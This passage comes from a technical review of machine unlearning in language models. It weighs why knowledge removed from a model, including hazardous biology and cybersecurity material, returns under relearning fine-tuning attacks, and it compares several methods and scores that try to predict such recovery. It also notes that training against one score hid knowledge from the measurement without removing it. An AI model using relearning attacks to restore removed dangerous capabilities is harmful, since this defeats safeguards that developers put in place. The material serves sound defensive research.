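LACUNA fixes where a model stores a fact but not how many pathways use it. Within its 5% of the weights, a group's details might depend on one pathway or on several that could replace each other, and nobody counted them. OracleGrad could change all of those weights at once, and its success with email addresses suggests that the number of pathways may matter little if an intervention reaches everything that stores a fact. Redundancy would then be a danger mainly for methods that miss some pathways, and a useful forecast would have to combine the number of pathways with the share that a given method reaches.

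Researchers could adapt LACUNA to test this. They could plant some facts in one set of weights and others in two separate sets, keep the number of training examples the same, and then unlearn using only one of the sets. Planting a fact in two sets wouldn't guarantee that either set is enough on its own, because the model might split the fact between them. Before unlearning, the researchers would have to disable each set in turn and check that the model still knew the fact.

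A positive result would still only concern planted facts, and models may store ordinary facts differently. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that it may be too rigid to assume a fact is stored in a few neurons. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not localise memories very much. Their preliminary tests also suggest that a model can store planted facts in almost any weights it is given. Masks made of whole attention heads and neurons worked about as well as masks of scattered individual weights, so where the facts were planted reveals little about where the model would have stored them by itself.

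There is some evidence of localised storage in models that nobody has trained this way. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found individual weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models, and ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge. But they selected concepts for which they could find such vectors, so the result may not extend to most knowledge.

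LACUNA gives the oracle another advantage by storing facts about the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained in separate weights. OracleGrad can therefore change all the weights for the first group without touching those for the second. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this separation, so an edit in exactly the right place could still damage retained facts that share the same weights, even if the forgotten fact had only one pathway.

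## Is overlap with retained knowledge a better explanation than redundancy?

Unlearning a fact does more damage when the fact shares weights with retained facts, and this overlap might also explain why forgotten facts return. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to modify a particular virus. Training that lowers the probability of the answer may work by weakening what the model knows about viruses in general, so the model can no longer recall that fact or many harmless ones. Fine-tuning on almost any text about viruses could then restore the general knowledge. The model would recall the forgotten fact again, because unlearning never changed the weights specific to it.

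If overlap explains recovery, a capability with only one pathway can come back if that pathway uses representations shared with other knowledge. Overlap also explains better than redundancy why training on some forgotten facts restores others that are independent of them. Repairing a representation that two facts share would restore both, but if each fact had its own spare pathway, it isn't clear why training on one would reconnect the other's.

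### Measuring entanglement

Maini and colleagues used the term "knowledge entanglement" for a side effect they saw on the TOFU benchmark. When Llama-2-7B unlearned some of the fictitious authors with GradDiff, its answers about the retained fictitious authors got much worse, and its answers about real authors deteriorated less. The term describes this damage, so it can't explain it. An explanation needs something that can be measured in the model before unlearning.

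Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed such a measure for image classifiers, which Wybitul and colleagues call the Variance Entanglement Score. It compares how widely the examples spread within the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$ with how far apart the two sets are:

$$\text{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

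Here $\phi_i$ is the model's late-layer representation of example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the average representations of the retained and forgotten examples, and $\mu$ is the average over all the examples. A higher score means more entanglement. Suppose each representation is a single number. If the retained examples sit at 0 and 2 and the forgotten ones at 4 and 6, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Moving the forgotten examples to 2 and 4 raises it to 2/1, or 2.

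Zhao and colleagues divided the same training images into forget and retain sets with low, medium and high entanglement. Every unlearning method they tried did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that train the model to give forgotten images a wrong label did especially badly, perhaps because similar retained images took on the wrong label too. But they varied entanglement by choosing different images to forget, which may also have differed in other ways.

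The score depends only on averages and spreads, so a fact with one pathway and a fact with five could have the same score.

### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model. They used Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to concentrate a capability in weights that a developer can later delete. In each layer, the method reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on Wikipedia articles about biology can change only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, training switches the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. Training on the remaining articles can change all the weights.

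Wybitul and colleagues applied the masking to their six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. With more masking, the representations of biology text were further from those of other text, according to the Variance Entanglement Score and two other measures. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%. The researchers left the reserved weights in place and then unlearned biology with three ordinary methods, which used no information about how the models had been trained.

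They compared the models at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4. Models with at least 60% masking showed the fourfold reduction in retain damage mentioned earlier under two methods, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. Under the third method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the damage was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, however, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the models showed no clear order under RMU.

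This is good evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral damage. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed other properties of the models, and redundancy could be one of them. Confining biology to a few reserved weights might leave it with fewer pathways, but nobody counted the pathways. More importantly for the overlap hypothesis, the researchers didn't attack the models after unlearning, so we don't know whether entangled biology knowledge comes back faster.

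Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning attack on a model of the same size after deleting its reserved weights. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain the biology performance of an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A model trained without any biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles needed 350. By that comparison, deleting the reserved weights came close to true removal. But the deletion would have removed every biology pathway inside those weights, however many there were, so the result is as compatible with the redundancy explanation as with the overlap explanation.

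### Filtering out the common part of an update

Another way to test the overlap hypothesis is to change the unlearning method so that it avoids common representations. To see how this could work, consider one weight matrix. Each token changes it by the product of two vectors,

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $a$ has two coordinates, one that is large for any question about a capital city and one that is specific to France. For France $a$ is $(10, 1)$, and for Spain it is $(10, 0)$. An update in proportion to France's activation changes the output for France by $10\times10+1\times1=101$ units and the output for Spain by 100. If the first coordinate is removed from the update, the output for France changes by 1 and the output for Spain doesn't change. A larger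 step can make up for the smaller effect.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured how much the updates for unlearning different facts overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. The update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid being the capital of Spain, but about 0.1 with updates for facts of a different kind, such as what salt contains.

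CIR removes the common part automatically. It collects the activations entering each MLP matrix while the model reads the forget set, then finds their average and their principal components. Before each update it subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the average, giving $a'$, and then along the leading components $v_i$:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They combined this with a loss they call MLP breaking, which makes each MLP's output on forget-set text point in a direction unrelated to its original output.

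Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of attack as Deeb and Roger. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best existing method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the existing methods' reductions were close to zero. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once it had raised the loss on general text by 0.1%. Under the same limit, no existing method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point even before an attack, so they let those methods raise the loss 30 times as much.

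### Fifty runs and a threshold

Sondej and Yang also looked for a connection between damage and recovery across 50 unlearning runs on the cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack raised accuracy, but never above the recorded level, so it undid only the forgetting that came after the 0.1% threshold. They suggest that this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage in their experiments, found high recovery.

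They chose the threshold by trial and error as the highest one at which the pattern held. At a threshold of zero, the pattern would hold almost automatically, because an attack would rarely push a model above its original accuracy. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one dataset, so the 0.1% figure may not apply elsewhere. The lasting forgetting also came earlier in each run than the rest, so it is unclear whether damage or timing made it last.

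Developers can watch for this kind of damage as a warning sign during unlearning. It is therefore more like post-unlearning scores, such as the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, than anything measurable in the original model.

### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, revised the method. RepSelect works as follows:

1. Train a small temporary add-on to the weights on the forget set, so that the unwanted behaviour appears clearly.
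2. Go through the forget set once and add up the gradients for each MLP matrix without applying them.
3. Find the 512 leading components of the summed gradient, on both the activation side and the gradient side, and shrink each one in proportion to its size.
4. Apply the result as a single update and discard the add-on.

CIR shrinks components instead of removing them completely. A component ten times as large as the smallest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its original size.

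Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five forget sets. Three sets contained knowledge, and two contained tendencies (sycophancy and condoning cruelty to animals). They stopped every method at the same small change in the model's predictions on general text. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative, measured after a relearning attack.

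Much of that advantage existed before the attack. On hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B originally gave the correct answers an average probability of 16.0%. NPO lowered this to 13.7%, and the attack raised it to 14.8%. RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%, and the attack raised it to 3.8%. The attack therefore restored 1.8 of the 14 percentage points that RepSelect had removed, and 1.1 of the 2.3 that NPO had removed. That is a smaller share for RepSelect, but the larger difference is in how much each method could remove within the limit on damage. On tendencies, the other methods initially removed about as much as RepSelect, but the attack restored everything they had removed. Even there, RepSelect lastingly reduced the probability of each token in the cruelty data by only about 13%.

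To explain the difference, Sondej and colleagues measured how each method's weight changes were distributed across the leading components of the forget-set activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. RepSelect put about 6% of its change within these components into the top 50, compared with 33% to 41% for the other methods and 34% for a fine-tuning attacker. The match between the attacker and the other methods is weak evidence that the top components matter for recovery. All of them follow gradients computed on similar text, so the match would probably appear even if those components had nothing to do with recovery.

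The researchers got stronger evidence from an intervention in which they restricted unlearning to one band of components at a time. Bands with less variance generally produced deeper forgetting that was also harder to reverse. An attacker who trained only outside the top 512 components raised the probability to 2.7%, less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

One result doesn't fit the idea that damage makes forgetting reversible. As Sondej and colleagues relaxed the limit on damage a hundredfold, the probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. At the loosest setting, the model's MMLU score also fell from 71% to 49%, so general collapse may have made relearning harder, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Still, the most damaged model recovered the least. Where an update changes the model seems to matter more than the total damage it does.

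### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked individual components through unlearning and relearning. They computed the principal components of MLP activations on the forget set and called those with the most variance dominant and the rest minor. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack, the share of the change along component $v_k$ that the attack reverses is

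$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

A ratio of 1 means the activation has returned to its original position along that component. Unlearning changed the dominant components most, and their recovery ratios often exceeded 0.9. Minor components changed little, but those changes were more likely to last. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking.

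Xiao and colleagues derived both findings from a simplified model of training, in which activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights. If the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set, then after $T$ steps

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attack has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. By this formula a patient attacker would eventually recover both. Xiao and colleagues argue that this may not happen in practice, because minor components differ from one example to the next and the attacker's gradients along them tend to cancel.

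Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the leading components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP and with Deeb and Roger's collection of twentieth-century events. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after the attack; random guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
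|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU lowers accuracy by only 1 to 4 points on its own, but by a further 3 to 9 points when added to CIR. Stronger initial forgetting doesn't explain this extra benefit. When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally, adding MCU to CIR still lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

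They also removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the leading ones. Accuracy was then 37% to 38% on cybersecurity and 29% to 30% on biology, about the same as with CIR alone, so it matters which directions the method avoids. Other methods can also improve robustness. Combining CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose effects survive small changes, gave 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than MCU, but did worse than MCU on the other two datasets.

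### Shared with what?

These experiments are fairly strong evidence that changes to common representations are easy to reverse, but weaker evidence that forgotten and retained knowledge share those representations. CIR, MCU and the main version of RepSelect all find their components using only the forget set. A direction that recurs throughout texts about dangerous viruses could belong to English in general, to biology in general, or to the dangerous material itself. Only in the first two cases does it overlap with knowledge the model should keep.

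The RepSelect paper reports that in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading components accounted for 19.3% of the variance on hazardous biology text and 4.5% on ordinary biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the ratio was 1.4. Sondej and colleagues describe the leading components as shared, and in absolute terms they do account for a lot of the variation in ordinary text, so changing them is likely to cause damage. But judged by the ratio, they are the most specific to the hazardous text.

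The usual relearning attack can't show whether overlap with retained knowledge explains recovery, because it trains the model on other facts from the forget set. That training would repair anything the forgotten facts have in common, whether or not retained knowledge uses it. For example, disabling Qian and colleagues' shared inhibitor, which suppresses the whole forget set, would produce the same recovery without any overlap.

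Fine-tuning on harmless text is a better test, since it should restore the forgotten facts if the overlap hypothesis is right. The evidence is mixed. After NPO, training on ordinary biology text raised the probability of the hazardous answers from 13.7% to 14.2%, but the same training raised it from 16.0% to 16.6% in the original model, so the increase is not evidence of recovery. NPO had removed so little, though, that there wasn't much to recover. Sondej and Yang, however, describe a run of another method, Circuit Breakers, in which the method's own training on retained text abruptly reversed its earlier forgetting.

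A comparison between versions of RepSelect also gives some support for the overlap explanation. When Sondej and colleagues shrank the leading components more strongly, finding them from the retain set worked better than finding them from the forget set on three of the five datasets and about equally well on the other two. For facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the probability after the attack was 23.8% with the retain set and 37.5% with the forget set. But with gentler shrinking, the forget set tended to work better.

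### One pathway or several, private or shared

A capability can have one pathway or several, and other knowledge may or may not use them. The redundancy and overlap hypotheses disagree in only two of these four cases.

| | Private pathways | Shared pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **One pathway** | Both predict little recovery | Overlap predicts recovery, redundancy doesn't |
| **Several pathways** | Redundancy predicts recovery if the method misses some, overlap doesn't | Both predict recovery |

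Most real capabilities probably fall in the lower right, where the hypotheses can't be told apart. Widely known facts, for instance, are likely to occur in many contexts and to connect to a lot of other knowledge. Wu and colleagues' results with paraphrased training data depended on the wording of both the forget set and the retain set, which suggests that redundancy and overlap can matter at the same time.

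Sondej and Yang's example of the French capital may also involve both overlap and redundancy. The update for the English sentence overlapped heavily with the update for Spain's capital, but its similarity to the updates for translations of the same fact was only 0.54 for German, 0.16 for Russian and 0.04 for Portuguese. If the model can recall the capital in Russian by a partly separate route, unlearning in English could leave that route intact. This is only a hint of redundancy, because comparing gradients doesn't show that either route would work without the other.

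The remedies for overlap and redundancy may conflict. CIR and RepSelect confine the update to what is specific to the forget-set examples, so that it does less damage to retained knowledge and is harder to reverse. Such a narrow update could be more likely to miss another pathway to the same fact. A broader update would reach more pathways, but it would do so by changing common representations, which fine-tuning can repair. The attacks on CIR and RepSelect used questions and texts in the same language and much the same style as the forget set, so they would probably not have exposed a missed pathway.

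Overlap could also leave redundant pathways intact. If a developer stops unlearning once it has done a certain amount of damage to retained knowledge, removing a capability that overlaps heavily with that knowledge will reach the limit sooner, possibly before the method has reached every pathway. The surviving pathways would then be the direct cause of recovery, though they would have survived because of the overlap.

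Whether a model recalls well-connected facts better or worse than others after unlearning can depend on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored prompts about Harry Potter and US senators by how many people, places and events they mention and how close these are to the central figures in a network of co-occurrences. They call this entanglement, but it describes links within the forgotten subject, which might provide several routes to the same fact. Before unlearning, higher scores correlated with more correct answers (0.39 to 0.51). The correlation stayed positive (0.16 to 0.33) after a method that trains the model to give generic answers, but became negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs.

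Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent damages well-connected facts repeatedly, because many examples in the forget set share weights with them. When they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities, the answers changed in the expected directions. They regard this as causal evidence, but rewriting a prompt changes the clues the model receives, not how it stores the fact. They tested only prompts and ran no relearning attack. If the reversal holds up, though, researchers would need to interpret a connectivity score differently for each unlearning method.

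Separating the two hypotheses would require models from the two cases in which they predict different outcomes. Researchers could start with Wybitul and colleagues' six models, using a relearning attack at equal levels of forgetting to test whether the more entangled models recover more of the removed knowledge. To vary redundancy, they could reserve two groups of weights for biology instead of one and switch off each group in turn during training, so that each has to work alone. They would then need to confirm by ablation that either group is sufficient, unlearn biology with the same method in every model, and compare relearning in those models with learning in one that was never trained on the biology articles.

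## Do scores taken after unlearning predict recovery before an attack is run?

Several scores taken on an unlearned model can give some warning of how easily the lost knowledge will return. They come too late to help a developer choose an unlearning method, and none of them counts pathways. But researchers have compared them with the results of relearning attacks, so they are the closest tested measures to the forecast that the redundancy hypothesis calls for.

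After unlearning, the developer could also run an attack. A score is useful if it takes much less time or compute than the attack, or if it detects surviving knowledge that a particular attack would miss.

### Names that surface inside the model

J-Access tests whether the name of a forgotten TOFU author still surfaces inside a model that no longer outputs it. Each test question points to an author without giving the name. Song and colleagues take the activation $h_l$ at a middle or late layer $l$ and translate it into a score for every token:

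$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The matrix $J_l$ approximates the later layers' effect on the activation, averaged over ordinary text. $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the token scores. An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out $J_l$, so its readout of a layer can be wrong if unlearning has changed how that layer encodes information.

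A name counts as accessible if any part of it ranks among the top ten tokens at any of the layers and positions examined. Song and colleagues use only questions for which the unlearned model doesn't output the name. If $A$ is the share of those questions with an accessible name, and $u$, $r$ and $o$ mark the unlearned, retain-only and original models, then

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_u - A_r}{A_o - A_r}$$

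A score of 0 means the model matches the retain-only model, and a score of 1 means it matches the original. For example, shares of 50%, 20% and 60% give a score of 0.75.

They scored 398 unlearned models released by the OpenUnlearning project, covering eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and the names were significantly more accessible in 73% of the models than in the retain-only model. They then attacked a subset of these models by fine-tuning them on questions about some of the forgotten authors and testing them on questions about the others. An answer counted as revived if its word overlap with the correct answer rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. Excess revival is the share of revived answers minus the share in a retain-only model after the same attack. They also counted the training steps before the average probability of the correct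 answers reached half its original level.

| What they compared with J-Access | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, controlling for forgetting and utility | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each method | +0.45 |
| Excess revival, within each method, counting words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Excess revival, only models that pass a forgetting test | +0.18 |
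| Steps to recovery | −0.70 |

The correlation was positive within each of the eight methods, so the score does more than identify the weaker methods. It predicts how fast knowledge returns better than it predicts how much returns, unless the score also counts words from the answers.

The +0.18 correlation matters most to a developer, who would already have rejected a model that failed the forgetting test. Song and colleagues describe it only as a trend that remains positive. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation of −0.70 needs about 9 models, +0.35 about 32, and +0.18 about 120. They attacked only part of the 398, so the +0.18 may not be significant. Even if it is real, it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the models' ranks. J-Access may therefore be least informative about the models that most need a second check.

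The score also failed to predict which facts would return. Its AUROC for separating revived answers from the rest was 0.504, no better than guessing. The answer's probability before the attack did slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors improved them by only 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, so an attack on a few authors reopens it for all of them. This is close to Qian and colleagues' shared inhibitor. If they are right, counting the pathways behind each fact wouldn't predict which facts return either, because the same block would hold back facts regardless of how many pathways they have.

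### Testing the unlearned model's activations in the original model

A name can be readable without being usable, so an intervention is a better test. The Unlearning Depth Score, from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, uses the original model to check what the unlearned model's activations still contain. For each forgotten answer, the procedure is:

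1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's key words.
2. Run the retain-only model on the same text. Copy its residual stream at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts those words, and measure how far their log-probability falls. Repeat for every layer.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model.

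A large fall in step 2 means that the original model has information at that layer which the retain-only model lacks. If unlearning removed the information, the unlearned model's activations should cause an equally large fall. With $\Delta_l^{r}$ and $\Delta_l^{u}$ as the falls in steps 2 and 3, the score is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \min\!\big(\max(\Delta_l^{u},0),\,\Delta_l^{r}\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{r}}$$

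where the sums cover only layers with $\Delta_l^{r}$ above 0.05. Suppose two layers qualify, with falls of 1.5 and 0.5 from the retain-only model and 0.3 and 0.5 from the unlearned one. The score is 0.8/2.0, or 0.4. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain-only model.

The score was close to the share of the forget set that a model had never seen. Lee, Kim and Jo tested 1-billion-weight Llama models that had never seen 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and the models scored 0.00, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. The score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a best cut-off of 0.77.

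The intervention helps because it can detect knowledge that the logit lens misses. In one example, a model's knowledge of the answer "historical fiction" was 80% erased as measured by the logit lens, but only 21% erased as measured by the depth score. Unlearning had apparently moved the information into a form that the final matrix couldn't decode but the original model's later layers could still use. Depth also varied within a single model, as one that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind.

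The score needs a retain-only model, which is rarely available for knowledge learned in pretraining. But when Lee, Kim and Jo left out step 2 and averaged the falls in step 3, their ranking of 150 unlearned models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.994). A developer without a retain-only model could therefore compare candidate models, but could not judge how close any of them came to complete removal.

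### Does greater depth mean less recovery?

Lee, Kim and Jo fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set and found that the depth score stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the score before an attack strongly predicts whether the erasure will last. Stability doesn't establish this, because a score that stays the same while the model's answers return may be useless for predicting the return. They needed to check whether the models with lower scores recovered more.

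Song and colleagues provide some of that evidence by attacking GradDiff and RMU models chosen for their high or low depth scores. They also trained models with an added penalty on J-Access to test whether lowering that score would make forgetting last.

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Revival after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
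| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| No penalty on J-Access | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |

The deep models recovered far less than the shallow ones. General damage can't explain this for GradDiff, because the deep model also had higher utility (0.56 against 0.44). It can't be ruled out for RMU, because the comparison gives no utility figures for that method. The contrast is convincing, but it comes from a few models at the two ends of the scale, so it shows little about how well the score would rank models in the middle.

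The model without a penalty and the shallow GradDiff model had similar J-Access scores but very different revival rates, and the depth score ranked them correctly. But the depth score did not detect the effect of the penalty. As the penalty grew, J-Access fell and revival rose by 10 percentage points, while depth stayed about the same. Song and colleagues conclude that training hid the names from the measurement without removing the knowledge. J-Access can still be a useful warning as long as nobody trains a model to lower it.

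The depth score can't be used to measure how many pathways survive. Patching replaces everything the residual stream carries at the chosen positions, so the result could be the same whether one pathway survives or five.

### How far the weights moved

A much simpler score is the distance between the original and unlearned weights:

$$d = \lVert \theta_u - \theta_o \rVert_2$$

that is, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), tested it on small image classifiers. They made a network forget 500 CIFAR-10 images that were unusual for their class. (A retain-only model already recognises typical images, so there would be little to recover.) For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten images fell to about 50% and then returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. A retain-only model stayed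 at about 50% after the same attack.

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted the attack better. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy stayed high in every mixture for SCRUB, a vulnerable method, but collapsed at intermediate proportions for a model trained only on the retained data and for some of the more resistant methods. They found that the distance the weights moved was a more reliable sign of resistance than this collapse. One method they designed to produce the collapse did so without moving the weights far, and it resisted attacks less well than methods that moved them further.

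They then designed unlearning methods to increase distance. One method added random noise to every weight and then repaired the network on the retain set, and another rewarded distance directly. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods. So distance, unlike J-Access, remained linked to recovery when researchers optimised it, at least in these networks. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on test images. The comparison covers about a dozen methods and relies on plots, so it provides no correlation to compare with those for language models.

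How far a model's weights move during unlearning can't be used to tell whether knowledge was removed or the model was damaged at random. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until the weights had moved nearly as far as under their own unlearning method. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and an attack didn't raise it. Judged by distance, this model would have seemed robust, but it had forgotten so little that the attack had almost nothing to restore.

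### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues argue that the location of the change matters more than its size. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, compares the changes with the weights that matter most for each set of data. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a matrix, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget-set and retain-set text. The weight's importance for each set is

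$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change in every weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The score is high when the update changes weights that are important for the forget set and avoids those important for the retain set. Random noise changes both kinds of weights equally, so the score's two terms nearly cancel. Without the retain-set term, the noisy Qwen model would have scored higher than the one Chen and colleagues had unlearned.

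Chen and colleagues expect the score to predict recovery because of how fine-tuning works. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is the gradient at output $i$ multiplied by $x_j$. If $x_j$ is zero on retain-set text, fine-tuning on that text can't change any weight attached to input $j$, so an edit to such a weight should survive the attack. They note that the argument holds only for small changes, and that it weakens if the attacker has forget-set data, which makes these inputs active again.

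The argument also applies only to the weights that unlearning edited. If the model has another route to the same fact through unedited weights, fine-tuning could strengthen that route without undoing any of the edits. An alignment score could therefore be high for a redundant capability that returns easily.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on TOFU with two Llama 3.2 models, five unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set, which gave 30 unlearned models after they excluded any that had collapsed. They then fine-tuned each model on the forget and retain sets together and measured the increase in extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete when given the beginning. This attack raised extraction strength by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average in a model trained only on the retain set, so new learning contributed little to the increases in the unlearned models. In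 the table, a more negative correlation means a better prediction.

| Unlearned models | Weight distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 15 with 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| The 15 with 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| The 24 not made with the team's own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row addresses the worry that the score merely favours the method built on the same principle. However, the 30 models aren't independent, because each method contributes six of them. The score also separates types of method much better than it ranks methods of the same type. Multiplied by 100, it averaged 0.007 or less for four gradient-based methods, but 0.4 to 0.9 for an existing pruning method and more than 3 for the team's own.

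Among the four gradient-based methods, RMU had the highest average score in both Llama models, which should have meant the least recovery, but the removed capability recovered most after RMU. The score would be little help to a developer choosing among these methods, which are the ones in common use.

The team's own method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets weights to zero instead of training them. Within each row of an MLP matrix, it ranks the weights by

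$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

and deletes the top 3%. A larger $\beta$ protects the retain set more, and the last term favours weights large enough for their deletion to have an effect. In the smaller Llama model, extraction strength averaged 0.16 across three attacks, compared with 0.25 for NPO at nearly the same utility and 0.07 for a retain-only model. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the method lowered Qwen's accuracy to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set didn't restore it, but the MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. After RMU, MMLU stayed at 78.2%, but the attack raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%.

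The alignment gap takes 25 seconds to calculate for the 1-billion-weight model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack. $F$ and $R$ come from the original model, so a developer could calculate them before unlearning and see how many weights matter for the forget set alone. That count might serve as a score for the original model, but it would measure overlap with retained knowledge rather than redundancy.

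### When a larger change goes with more recovery

The depth score suggests that the more unlearning changes a model internally, the less the model recovers. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, report what looks like the opposite. They estimate each weight's Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Xu and colleagues also used, by averaging its squared gradient over a set of texts. With $\hat F_o$ and $\hat F_u$ as the lists of sensitivities before and after unlearning, the change is

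$$\Delta\text{CoFi} = \frac{\lVert \hat F_o - \hat F_u\rVert}{\lVert \hat F_o\rVert}\times 100\%$$

The change is calculated separately for the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text. In a test on WMDP using Llama-3.1-8B, with one model for each of 11 unlearning methods, the change on the forget set had a correlation of +0.65 with the accuracy regained in a relearning attack (p = 0.03). The models fell into three groups.

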